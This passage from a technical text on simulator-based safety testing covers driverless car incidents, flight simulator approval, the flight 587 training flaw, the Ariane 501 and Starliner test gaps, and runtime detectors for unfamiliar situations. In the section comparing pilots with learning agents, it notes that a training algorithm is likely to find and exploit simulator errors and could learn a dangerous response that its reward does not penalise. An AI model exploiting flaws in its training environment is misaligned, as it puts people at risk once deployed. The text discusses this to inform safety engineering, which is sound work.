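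The simulator can't confirm the figure of 99 percent either, because omitted hazards never harm anyone in it. That takes real use. If each trial has a chance *p* of causing harm and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the one that would make such a clean record only 5 percent likely:

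$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 percent after 300 trials without harm. The table applies the rule to the machine above, counting each hour as a trial.

| Share of harm removed | Harmful events in 10 million hours | Harm-free hours needed to show it |
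|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 300,000 |
| 99% | 10 | 3 million |
| 99.9% | 1 | 30 million |

Even these figures are optimistic. A machine that causes harm on average once in a million hours has only a 5 percent chance of running for 3 million hours without causing any. To pass the test reliably, it would have to cause harm much less often than its makers want to show.

The distances are even longer for road deaths. A common benchmark for American traffic is about one death per 148 million km. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 440 million km without a death to show that it does no worse.

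The assumption of independence often fails too. IDA, a research institute which advises the US Department of Defense, warns that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar point in Yoshida's interview *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* If all the traffic lights in a city go out and 98 percent of robotaxis cope, a fleet of 1,000 still has 20 cars in trouble at once. For the same reason, 1,000 identical cars driving safely through one storm provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent trials.

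### Tornadoes, elephants and floods

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has one of the largest records of real driving to compare with its simulations. Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles (about 320 million km) and billions of miles in virtual worlds when it introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. The model generates what the car's cameras and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) would detect in situations the fleet has rarely or never encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a fire and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume.

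The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data in the form its own sensors record. Engineers can change the car's driving in a recorded trip to see what would have happened, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or specify the weather or a whole scene in words.

Some of these scenes are based more closely on real data than others. A simulation can start from a recorded Waymo drive, or convert ordinary dashcam footage into what the car's sensors would have registered. Waymo says that conversion gives the most realistic and factual results because it starts from actual footage. A simulated elephant on a city street isn't based on such a recording, so its appearance and movement come from what Genie 3 learned from other videos. Waymo gives no figures for how accurately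 the model predicts what happens next.

Genie 3 is a real improvement on learning from road data alone, because its videos can supply hazards the fleet has never encountered. In the loading yard example, it adds outside evidence. But it can do this only for things that appear in its videos, and an engineer usually has to think to ask for them.

One of Waymo's published scenes shows a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. Two months after its publication, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The company recalled 3,791 driving systems.

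The car detected the water, and the failure was in the decision to continue. Waymo could evidently simulate floods, so it would be wrong to count this as a hazard missing from simulation. The recall report doesn't mention simulation, so it is unclear from the report whether Waymo had ever tested a fast road with deep water. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, which amounts to shrinking the competence region while engineers work on the policy.

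### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise (2024) published a redacted analysis of the causes by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired.

A human driver in the lane next to a Cruise car hit a woman. Cruise's software had been tracking both the woman and the other car, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path, and did not consider the possible effects of a collision between them. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before that car reached her. The Cruise car began to brake 0.25 seconds before contact, hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her with a front wheel, and stopped.

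The car moved off again less than a tenth of a second later. After a collision, its software chose between responses that included an emergency stop and pulling over to the outermost lane, based partly on where the impact had occurred. Just before contact, the lidar sensors used for this judgment could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front, so it chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map marked the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it drove on to find a better place to stop. It reached about 12 km/h with the woman underneath before slipping wheels triggered another stop.

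Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The system worked as designed, but the design handled the situation badly. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, is more critical of the car's driving, citing Exponent's own calculation that braking at the moment she landed in the lane would have prevented contact altogether.

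The published evidence doesn't establish whether Cruise's simulator left out a person trapped under the car. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes extensive simulation tests that the company ran after the crash, alongside a review of past driving data, to find out whether the same thing could happen again. The review took about three weeks, partly because the circumstances were so rare. Neither this report nor the readable parts of Exponent's analysis establish what Cruise had simulated before the crash.

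The crash shows that, to test for this kind of harm, a driving simulator has to keep running after the first impact, track where an injured person ends up, and reproduce what the sensors can't detect. Gigaflow leaves out the effects of an impact, so a policy trained in it couldn't learn that moving again after a collision may do more harm than the collision itself.

Koopman recommends a precaution that doesn't depend on foreseeing the exact accident. After a collision, the car should wait briefly for a remote worker to assess the scene, and it should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. In this case, remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. The drawback of waiting is that a stationary robotaxi blocks traffic. Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets in the past may have encouraged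 the company to make its cars clear the road quickly.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo designed its cars to stop for school buses and to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the change led some cars that had stopped for a school bus to drive on while its lights were still flashing, because their software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

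The rule against blocking buses had been in earlier software without causing this behaviour, and became dangerous only when combined with the new predictions. Waymo learned of the first known case, on 22 September, by monitoring its cars on real roads. By mid-November it knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, after validation it called successful, and filed the recall in December.

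Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses in November, after Waymo said it had changed the software. Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

Safeguards can also fail, as one did in Austin on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and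 nobody crashed. Physics engines don't model how often remote workers answer wrongly, so engineers would need to add such a model to test for this failure in simulation.

In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry involves 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. In one violation, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

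This recall report doesn't mention simulation either. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator NHTSA asked Waymo for every simulation related to its cars' behaviour around school buses. Without Waymo's answer, outsiders can't tell whether its simulations omitted the situation, included it but predicted the wrong behaviour, or were never run on the August release.

A simulator that includes school buses could in principle catch such a failure if engineers replay many bus encounters with every new release. The case also shows a weakness in counting safe kilometres, because each update creates a partly new policy. Thousands of harmless encounters under the old software were poor evidence about the August version. Strictly, the count in the rule of three starts again whenever an update might affect the hazard.

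### Doyle's catch

Both companies' failures involved features meant to help the cars handle difficult situations. Cruise designed the pull-over manoeuvre to get a car out of traffic after a collision, and Waymo wanted its cars to stay out of the way of buses.

Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that highly evolved systems, both living and engineered, become complex mainly to become robust, that is, to keep working when conditions change. They also point out that the added complexity can create new weaknesses. Each protective feature handles the disturbance its designers had in mind, but it can also activate at the wrong moment.

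The safety researcher David Woods drew a warning from this work in 2016 and called it Doyle's catch, after the control engineer John Doyle. Simulation and rapid prototyping are now so powerful that engineers can demonstrate almost anything if they make the conditions ideal enough. Real conditions are rarely ideal, and most of the work is making the system robust enough to handle them. A demonstration shows that a policy can succeed under some conditions, but to judge its safety, engineers need to know how it behaves under conditions they didn't choose.

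Doyle's catch suggests being suspicious of a success rate when the same team built both the policy and the simulated world used to test it. It is a general warning and doesn't provide an estimate of the gap between simulated and real performance for any particular machine.

### Searching for what is missing

Engineers look for omissions in several ways, but only some of these can add a new variable to the simulator's list.

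Engineers begin a hazard analysis on paper, going through each thing the machine does and asking how it could cause harm if it happened too early, too late, in the wrong place or not at all. If they ask when pulling over would be the wrong response to a collision, they arrive fairly directly at the case of a person trapped under the car. They can find a missing variable this way before anyone gets hurt, but only if they take strange answers seriously. In discussions of the Cruise crash, staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman concludes that developers' sense of which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

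Incident databases can include hazards that no designer had considered, and engineers can then add them to the simulator, much as aviation has long used accidents to improve pilot training. The drawback is that somebody usually has to be harmed first, although near misses also help. A database can also omit important details if its forms have no field for them. An entry that recorded only "pedestrian collision, low speed" would leave out what made the Cruise crash so severe.

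Automated failure search works inside the simulator. In one common form, a program looks for the most probable conditions under which the policy fails. In the notation used earlier for randomized simulators, it solves:

$$\max_{\xi\in\Xi}\; p(\xi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi;\xi) > d$$

Here ξ is one complete setting of the simulator, *p*(ξ) is its estimated probability in real use, and the condition requires the policy's safety cost to exceed the budget *d*. The program runs a setting, measures how close the policy came to causing harm, and uses the result to choose the next setting. This finds rare failures much faster than random sampling.

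Engineers need such a program because there are too many combinations to test them all. With 20 properties that can each take five values, there are about 95 trillion complete settings. Engineers can easily cover every pair of values, since there are only 4,750. But the Cruise crash needed at least five conditions at once: a pedestrian stopped in the next lane, a driver hit her, the impact threw her into the car's path, she was mostly hidden from the lidar, and the map had an error. Choosing values for five of the 20 properties gives about 48 million combinations.

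But the search covers only Ξ, the settings the simulator can represent. It can find a new and deadly combination of friction, darkness and a hidden pedestrian. In the loading yard, it would try every speed and angle across the plate and rate them all safe, because no setting in Ξ includes a pit.

Fault injection, a related method, corrupts the information that passes between parts of the machine. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, recommend testing software with combinations of valid and invalid values. Koopman (2018) describes a tool that alters messages on a running vehicle's internal network while a separate monitor checks whether the vehicle breaks a safety rule. Fault injection can expose software that reacts badly to values its programmers never expected. For example, it could make a robot's position sensor give nonsensical readings,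 but it can't reveal that a plate is loose.

A generative world model such as Genie 3 may add an object that no engineer asked for, because such objects appeared in its training videos. The object could reveal a variable the engineers left out, but it could equally have no basis in reality, like the white cup that other video models added to a robot's workspace. Someone then has to check whether the hazard exists in the real world.

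Real pilot tests, in which a small number of machines work under close supervision, can expose hazards that nobody imagined, recorded or programmed, but they are slow to find rare ones. A hazard that occurs on average once in 10,000 hours has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a 1,000-hour pilot, and raising that chance to 95 percent would take 30,000 hours. The hazard also has to exist where the pilot takes place, so a year of driving in a desert city gives little information about ice.

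The pilot also exposes people to the danger it is meant to find, so supervision matters. Koopman argues that Cruise removed the human safety supervisors from its cars too early, despite many warning incidents. A supervisor in the car could have kept it from dragging the woman and might have braked before the first impact. Engineers would still have learned that the software misjudged the collision, and she would probably have been hurt less severely.

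## Flight simulators and hardware-in-the-loop testing

Airline pilots practise engine failures and other emergencies in flight simulators, where a crash wastes only time. Aviation authorities accept this practice only in simulators that engineers have compared with the real aircraft. Rocket and spacecraft builders use a related method, hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which real equipment runs inside a simulated flight. Both industries have had serious accidents or failures that a better simulation might have prevented.

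### How a flight simulator earns approval

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves training simulators under Part 60 of the aviation regulations. The current text, eCFR's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), and its technical appendices require roughly the following:

1. Test pilots fly the real aircraft through planned manoeuvres while instruments record its motion and the position of its controls. The evidence for approval must normally include the manufacturer's flight-test data, though the FAA may also accept predictions and engineering simulations.
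2. Engineers use the data to build an aerodynamic model, which computes the forces on the aircraft.
3. The simulator repeats the recorded manoeuvres, and engineers check that the results match within set tolerances. In a normal climb, for example, the airspeed must be within 3 knots of the recorded value and the rate of climb within 5 percent or 100 feet per minute.
4. A pilot qualified on the aircraft flies a list of tasks and confirms that the simulator handles like the real thing "within the normal operating envelope", meaning the usual range of speeds, angles and loads. The pilot must note any exceptions.
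5. The FAA evaluates the simulator and issues a Statement of Qualification, which the operator must display beside it.

For each force, the aerodynamic model uses a formula of this kind:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,V^2 S\; C(\alpha, \beta, \delta)$$

Here ρ is the air density, *V* the airspeed and *S* the wing area. The coefficient *C* comes from large tables and depends on the angle of attack α (how steeply the air meets the wing), the sideslip β (how far to one side of the nose the air comes from) and the control positions δ. The formula gives an answer for any angles, but the answer is reliable only where flights or wind-tunnel tests supplied good values for *C*.

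Full flight simulators have four qualification levels, from A to D, and the level determines how much real flying they can replace. When it announced Part 60, the FAA (2006) said that airlines have been able to use the most advanced simulators for up to 100 percent of required training and testing since 1980. A pilot's first flight in a new type of aircraft may therefore be with passengers on board, next to a supervising captain.

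To keep the approval, the operator must also repeat the tests regularly, get changes to the evaluated software approved where the rules require it, and tell the FAA when relevant new data about the aircraft become available.

Using a simulator still involves some danger, because test pilots must first fly the real aircraft to collect the data. But only a few pilots take that risk, in carefully planned flights, and thousands of others can then train in the simulator. Test pilots don't cover every condition an aircraft could end up in, so the simulator's model is least reliable in the extreme situations where a mistake would be most dangerous.

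### How well simulator training carries over

Researchers often measure the benefit of a simulator by the hours of aircraft practice it saves:

$$\text{transfer effectiveness} = \frac{Y_0 - Y_x}{x}$$

*Y*₀ is the number of hours that students need in the aircraft without a simulator, and *Y_x* is the number they need after *x* hours in one. Povenmire and Roscoe (1973) measured this for students learning to fly a light aircraft, in *Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*:

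| Hours in the simulator | Hours in the aircraft before passing the flight test | Aircraft hours saved per simulator hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 0.68 |

The first three hours in the simulator saved about five hours in the aircraft, while the last four saved less than one. The training carried over to the aircraft, but extra hours in the same simulator soon added little.

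Hours saved in ordinary lessons are weak evidence that simulators prepare pilots for emergencies. Gawron (2002), in NASA's *Airplane Upset Training Evaluation Report*, tested 40 newly hired airline pilots in a real aircraft modified to imitate dangerous situations. All 40 recovered from a sudden change in the wind, which airlines routinely practise in simulators. Their recoveries from stalls caused by ice were inadequate, and few knew how to use banking to lower a nose that had risen too far. This suggests that pilots handle emergencies they have practised much better than others, although the study can't separate the effect of practice from the difficulty of each situation.

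### American Airlines flight 587

Simulator training can also make a pilot worse at handling the real aircraft, an effect instructors call negative training. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, lost its tail fin shortly after take-off from New York and crashed, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

The aircraft had flown through wake turbulence, the swirling air behind another large jet. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) concludes that the first officer responded by pushing the rudder pedals back and forth. The rudder is a hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. In about seven seconds, his pedal movements built up so much sideslip that the load on the fin reached about twice the maximum its designers expected in service. The fin broke off, although it had met its design requirements.

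He had practised recovering from wake turbulence during four sessions in American's simulator between 1997 and 2000. The instructor told pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet. The simulated aircraft rolled about 10 degrees one way, then past 90 degrees the other. To make sure it rolled that far, the airline had programmed the simulator to ignore the rudder and roll controls until the aircraft reached 50 degrees of bank or 10 seconds had passed. The controls then regained their effect over 1.3 seconds.

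The pilots didn't know that their controls were switched off, and instructors told them to react quickly. In reinforcement learning terms, the transition model gave the same next state whatever the pilot did with those controls, whereas in a real aircraft they would have worked from the start. The NTSB points out that a pilot could learn to hold the controls fully over so that recovery would start as soon as the controls worked again.

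The simulator was misleading in other ways too:

- It exaggerated the danger of wake turbulence. In pilots' reports from 1988 to 1999, large aircraft usually banked by 30 degrees or less in another aircraft's wake, and never by more than 60.
- It could not reproduce the sideways forces that pilots feel when they use a lot of rudder, and the exercise didn't show how much sideslip would build up.
- Its pedals moved too far. At 240 knots, the A300-600's pedals should stop at 7.9 degrees, but investigators could push the simulator's to between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees. A pilot trained on it could be surprised by how little pedal movement the real rudder needed.

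After the crash, six pilots tried the exercise with different combinations of roll control and rudder. In four trials with prescribed methods, the average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees, whichever method they used. The exercise therefore gave pilots little information about which response was best.

American had received warnings. In 1997, Airbus's chief test pilot wrote to colleagues that training simulators were "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles", and he discussed his concerns with the airline. One of American's own managers warned that the simulators were inaccurate at high angles of attack and would probably give pilots false confidence. The airline replied that it taught pilots to use the rudder smoothly and only when the other controls weren't enough. Its simulator engineers said the exercises stayed within valid data. Even if the aerodynamic data were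 valid, the exercise was unrealistic because the controls were switched off.

It is hard to tell how much the simulator contributed to the crash. A captain recalled that the same first officer made rapid, full rudder movements in wake turbulence on a flight in 1997, and said the airline's training course had taught him to. But the first officer didn't have his first simulator session until November of that year, so he may have learned this in the classroom part of the course in March.

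The NTSB found that the exercise "could have caused" him to overestimate wake turbulence and respond too aggressively. It named his unnecessary rudder movements as the probable cause, and the sensitive rudder system and parts of the training course as contributing factors. Two of the five board members wanted the training listed before the rudder system. They argued that the rudder system had caused no such problem in about 16 million hours of testing and use before a pilot with this training flew it.

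American later changed the exercise. Instructors now put the simulated aircraft into an unusual position, freeze it, discuss the situation and then hand over working controls. The NTSB also suggested that simpler equipment, such as a computer screen, might be better for some of this training because it is less likely to give pilots false information.

### Simulating a full stall

American's course left out full stalls, in which the wings lose much of their lift, because its simulators couldn't reproduce them. For the same reason, manufacturers' test pilots wanted simulator training to stop at the stall warning.

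That left pilots with little practice in a deadly situation. In 2009, the crew of Colgan Air flight 3407 responded wrongly to a stall warning near Buffalo, New York, and 50 people died. Congress then required airlines to provide stall training, and in 2016 the FAA extended Part 60 to cover full stalls and other unusual situations.

A simulator used for full-stall training now needs an aerodynamic model that extends at least 10 degrees past the stall angle of attack. Flight data are scarce in that range because collecting them is dangerous, so the FAA accepts the best available data and, beyond the stall, a model that matches the general behavior of that type of aircraft. A pilot who has experienced stalls in that aircraft or a similar one must judge whether the simulator is realistic enough.

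The new rules also require a display that shows the instructor when the simulated aircraft leaves the model's valid range. American's exercise weakened the controls to force the aircraft into an upset while a pilot was flying, which the rules generally forbid.

### What the 737 MAX simulators left out

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor gave too high a reading for the angle of attack, and an automatic system called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

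Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would handle MCAS activating by mistake. According to a 2019 NTSB safety recommendation report, the test moved the simulated tail surface as MCAS would, but didn't include a faulty sensor. In the accidents, the sensor fault that triggered MCAS also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. Pilots in Boeing's test therefore faced an easier problem than the accident crews did.

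The training simulators also had errors, which Boeing corrected after both crashes. In May 2019, the company said that it had changed their software to make them representative across different flight conditions.

The test of MCAS simulated the right hazard but not the other effects of the fault that caused it. Engineers can make the same mistake with a robot if they simulate a motor stopping but not the camera failure caused by the same broken cable.

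### Putting real equipment in a simulated flight

Hardware-in-the-loop testing reduces the number of parts that engineers have to model. The machine's real controller sits on a test bench with the software it will use in service, and a computer simulates the rest of the machine and its surroundings. A test repeats these steps:

1. The simulation computes the machine's state, such as its position, speed and tilt.
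2. It calculates what each sensor would measure, and electronic circuits turn the results into the signals a real sensor would send.
3. The real controller reads the signals and issues its commands.
4. The test equipment measures the commands. If the test includes real motors, it can also apply loads to them, for example by pushing against a motor that moves a rudder.
5. The simulation uses the commands to compute the next state.

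The simulation has to run in real time because the controller's clock keeps running. If the controller expects new readings every Δt seconds, then:

$$T_{\text{read commands}} + T_{\text{simulate}} + T_{\text{send signals}} \le \Delta t$$

A controller that runs on a one-millisecond cycle leaves one millisecond for all three steps. If the simulation takes longer, the controller receives old data, and the test may show problems that the real machine doesn't have or hide problems that it does have.

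Engineers can also inject faults, such as a disconnected sensor, a frozen reading or a late message, without endangering the machine. According to NASA's software handbook, running software on its intended equipment can reveal problems with clocks and delays that earlier tests miss.

### Ariane 501

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996) traced the loss to two identical inertial units, which measure a rocket's position and movement.

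The units used software from the earlier Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the sensors before launch and served no purpose after lift-off, but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit and the backup unit shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then read the active unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

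Before the flight, engineers had run many complete simulations with much of the real equipment connected, but with software models in place of the two inertial units. They had originally planned to connect the real units and feed them simulated sensor signals. They changed their minds in 1992 for four reasons:

- The units had already passed, or would pass, their own tests.
- The laboratory's electronics could not produce signals precise enough to check the accuracy of the navigation.
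- Engineers could simulate failures of a unit only with a model.
- The units worked in cycles of 1 millisecond, while the laboratory's simulation took 6.

Lions and colleagues accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the engineers had taken a definite risk. Including the real units would have been worth the loss of precision, because engineers could check the precision of the navigation separately and the tests could have revealed the failure.

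An overflow in Feldt's aircraft-braking simulator, described earlier, made a dangerous policy look safe. The Ariane tests had the opposite problem, because the real units could overflow but their simulated replacements didn't reproduce this.

Testing real equipment wouldn't have been enough without realistic inputs. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions such as those of launch, but never with Ariane 5's flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave that path out of its specification. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual flight path and reproduced the failure.

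The backup didn't help because both units had the same software. The designers had prepared for random hardware faults, in which one unit breaks and the other takes over. Even repeated simulations of such a fault would not have revealed an error that stops both units together.

### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule had a different gap in its testing when it first flew, without a crew, in December 2019. According to SpaceNews, the capsule read the time from its rocket too early in the countdown, which left its clock 11 hours off. It therefore missed the engine burn that should have put it on course for the International Space Station and never docked.

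NASA and Boeing then checked the software for the rest of the mission and found a second error, which could have made the service module collide with the crew capsule when the two separated before re-entry. They corrected it, and the capsule landed safely.

Boeing had tested the launch with real equipment, sending electronics loaded with Starliner's flight software to the rocket maker's laboratory in Denver, according to Aerospace America. But *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* (Weitering, 2020) reports that the company tested the mission in "chunks" rather than all at once, because a single run from launch to docking would take more than 25 hours. The programme manager said that the team had considered this adequate and hadn't taken shortcuts.

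Testing a mission one phase at a time can hide an error that starts in one phase and causes harm in the next. For example, if engineers start each phase with the correct time, the orbit test won't reveal a clock that was set wrongly at launch. Robot training has the same problem when rollouts always start from a clean state, because a real robot may start a task with an object already slipping from its gripper.

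The joint investigation made 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation, according to Via Satellite (2020). One was to run an end-to-end test before each flight with as much flight hardware as possible, as Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* reports. Boeing later ran such a rehearsal with astronauts and flight controllers, from 26 hours before the simulated launch through docking to landing, according to SpaceDaily's *Starliner completes full space station mission simulation*.

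The longer test addressed the known gap, but Starliner had other problems. On its first crewed flight, in 2024, several thrusters failed as it approached the station, and NASA later brought the capsule back empty. The Space Review reports that tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. A mission rehearsal can reveal this kind of failure only if it uses hot thrusters or simulates their heating.

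Someone also has to examine the failures that simulations do reveal. NASA's inspector general found that NASA had not used its limited contractual right to see Boeing's flight simulator training data, and so had not fully analysed the simulation failures.

### Pilots compared with learning agents

A simulator that works well for pilots may still be unsafe for training a learning agent. American Airlines' A300 pilots received about 225 hours of initial training, then about 25 hours of classes and simulator sessions every nine months. OpenAI's best Rubik's cube policy had about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A pilot is unlikely to come across a small error in an aerodynamic table during a few sessions, but a training algorithm tries far more actions and is much more likely to find the error and exploit it.

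Pilots also have knowledge from outside the simulator. They have flown other aircraft, they know that a simulator can't reproduce every force, and an instructor can tell them to ignore an unrealistic result. A learning agent usually has only its observations and reward. If an agent had trained on American's exercise with a reward for quick recovery, applying full rudder while the controls were off would not have reduced its reward. The exercise also had no penalty for overloading the tail fin, so the agent could easily have learned the same dangerous response.

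Flight 587 shows that human knowledge isn't complete protection either. During training, the pilots knew they were in a simulator, but they didn't know that it wasn't responding to their controls.

Much of the approval process would be useful for learning agents. Engineers can compare a simulator with recordings of the real machine, state the range in which it is valid, and repeat the comparison after every change. They can also end a rollout when the agent leaves that range, as Degrave and colleagues did in their fusion plasma simulations. But the FAA's tests use a fixed list of manoeuvres, which works because airline pilots mostly fly in standard ways. A learned policy may behave in ways that no list includes, so engineers would also have to check the simulator on the finished policy's behaviour.

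Hardware-in-the-loop tests run in real time, so they are better suited to that final check than to training. A single test bench would need about 34 days to collect the experience that ANYmal's simulated copies gathered in under 20 minutes. Once a policy is finished, a few hours on the bench can reveal a delayed signal or an overflow in the real controller. But the surroundings are still simulated, so a bench test can't reveal a hazard missing from the simulation, such as the loose steel plate in the loading yard.

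## Detecting when an agent has left what its model covers

Tests before deployment can't cover every situation, so engineers also give robots runtime detectors, programs that raise an alarm when the robot may have left its competence region. Different detectors answer different questions. Is the input unfamiliar? Is the model's prediction wrong? Is the next action dangerous? The answers often agree, but they don't have to:

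| Situation | Unfamiliar input | Wrong prediction | Dangerous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new lamp changes the colours on the table, and the objects move as predicted | Yes | No | No |
| A familiar-looking floor has become slippery, and a block slides too far without hitting anything | No | Yes | No |
| An arm moves a familiar knife toward a hand, and the model correctly predicts the contact | No | No | Yes |

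A detector for unfamiliar images would stop the robot because of the lamp and let it continue with the knife.

### Distance from the training data

The simplest detector compresses the current camera image into a list of numbers, φ(*x*), and finds the most similar image in the training data:

$$d(x) = \min_i \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(x_i)\rVert$$

A large distance between a new image and the recorded ones means the recordings contain nothing similar. The program can compute this distance as soon as the image arrives, before the robot acts. But the distance can be small when the floor is slippery, because a slippery floor can look exactly like a dry one, and it can be large when only a harmless background has changed.

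Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, compared detectors on recordings of a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to handle cables in a data centre. The usual failure was a dropped cable. A detector based on distance from safe recordings classified 66 percent of the runs correctly, while one based on a world model's uncertainty about its own predictions classified 92 percent correctly. The test had only 16 runs, nine of them failures, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is large.

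Distance is even less reliable for imagined states. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on a simulated car that had never entered a danger zone. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, its video showed the car jumping to a safe place. That imagined state looks familiar, so its distance is small. A safety check based on familiar states alone recognized 56 percent of the unsafe situations. Considering the action as well raised this to 87 percent, and a measure of ensemble disagreement reached 95 percent.

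### Ensemble disagreement

Ensemble disagreement, used earlier as a training penalty, can also trigger an alarm while the robot works. The program can compute it without observing the outcome of an action, so the warning can come before the robot moves.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether this works when the world changes. They used Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, and three models that predict compressed camera images. In 200 pairs of rollouts, they changed the physics partway through one rollout of each pair and left the other alone. The table shows how much each quantity was multiplied by the change:

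| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Ensemble disagreement | Gap between predicted and observed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Sudden shove, when it happens | 11.2 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became much less accurate, but the models disagreed less with one another. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of normal rollouts went off in only 2 percent of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

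Khan and Šiljak altered the models' inputs and traced the problem to the models not using how the block had responded to the last push, which is where a change in friction shows up. They used only its position. When every model leaves out the same evidence, that evidence can't make their predictions disagree, so adding more such models wouldn't help.

Under normal conditions, disagreement tracked the real error of single-step predictions fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56, but the correlation fell to almost nothing over longer imagined rollouts. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a similar limit with five models. The correlation was 0.678 when the robot behaved much as it did in the training data, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when it acted at random.

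These results don't show that every uncertainty signal fails. Ward and colleagues also changed the friction in Push-T, and the uncertainty estimate from their single model, which predicts its own margin of error from a longer history, generally rose. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which design choice caused the different results.

### The gap between prediction and outcome

A robot can also compare each prediction with what its sensors then measure. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, the gap between the two grew after every change listed in the table. The gap reflects even errors that all the models share, because the predictions are compared with real measurements.

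One large gap may be noise, so engineers often add up the gaps over time. A standard method, the cumulative sum, subtracts a normal allowance *k* from each gap *e* and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

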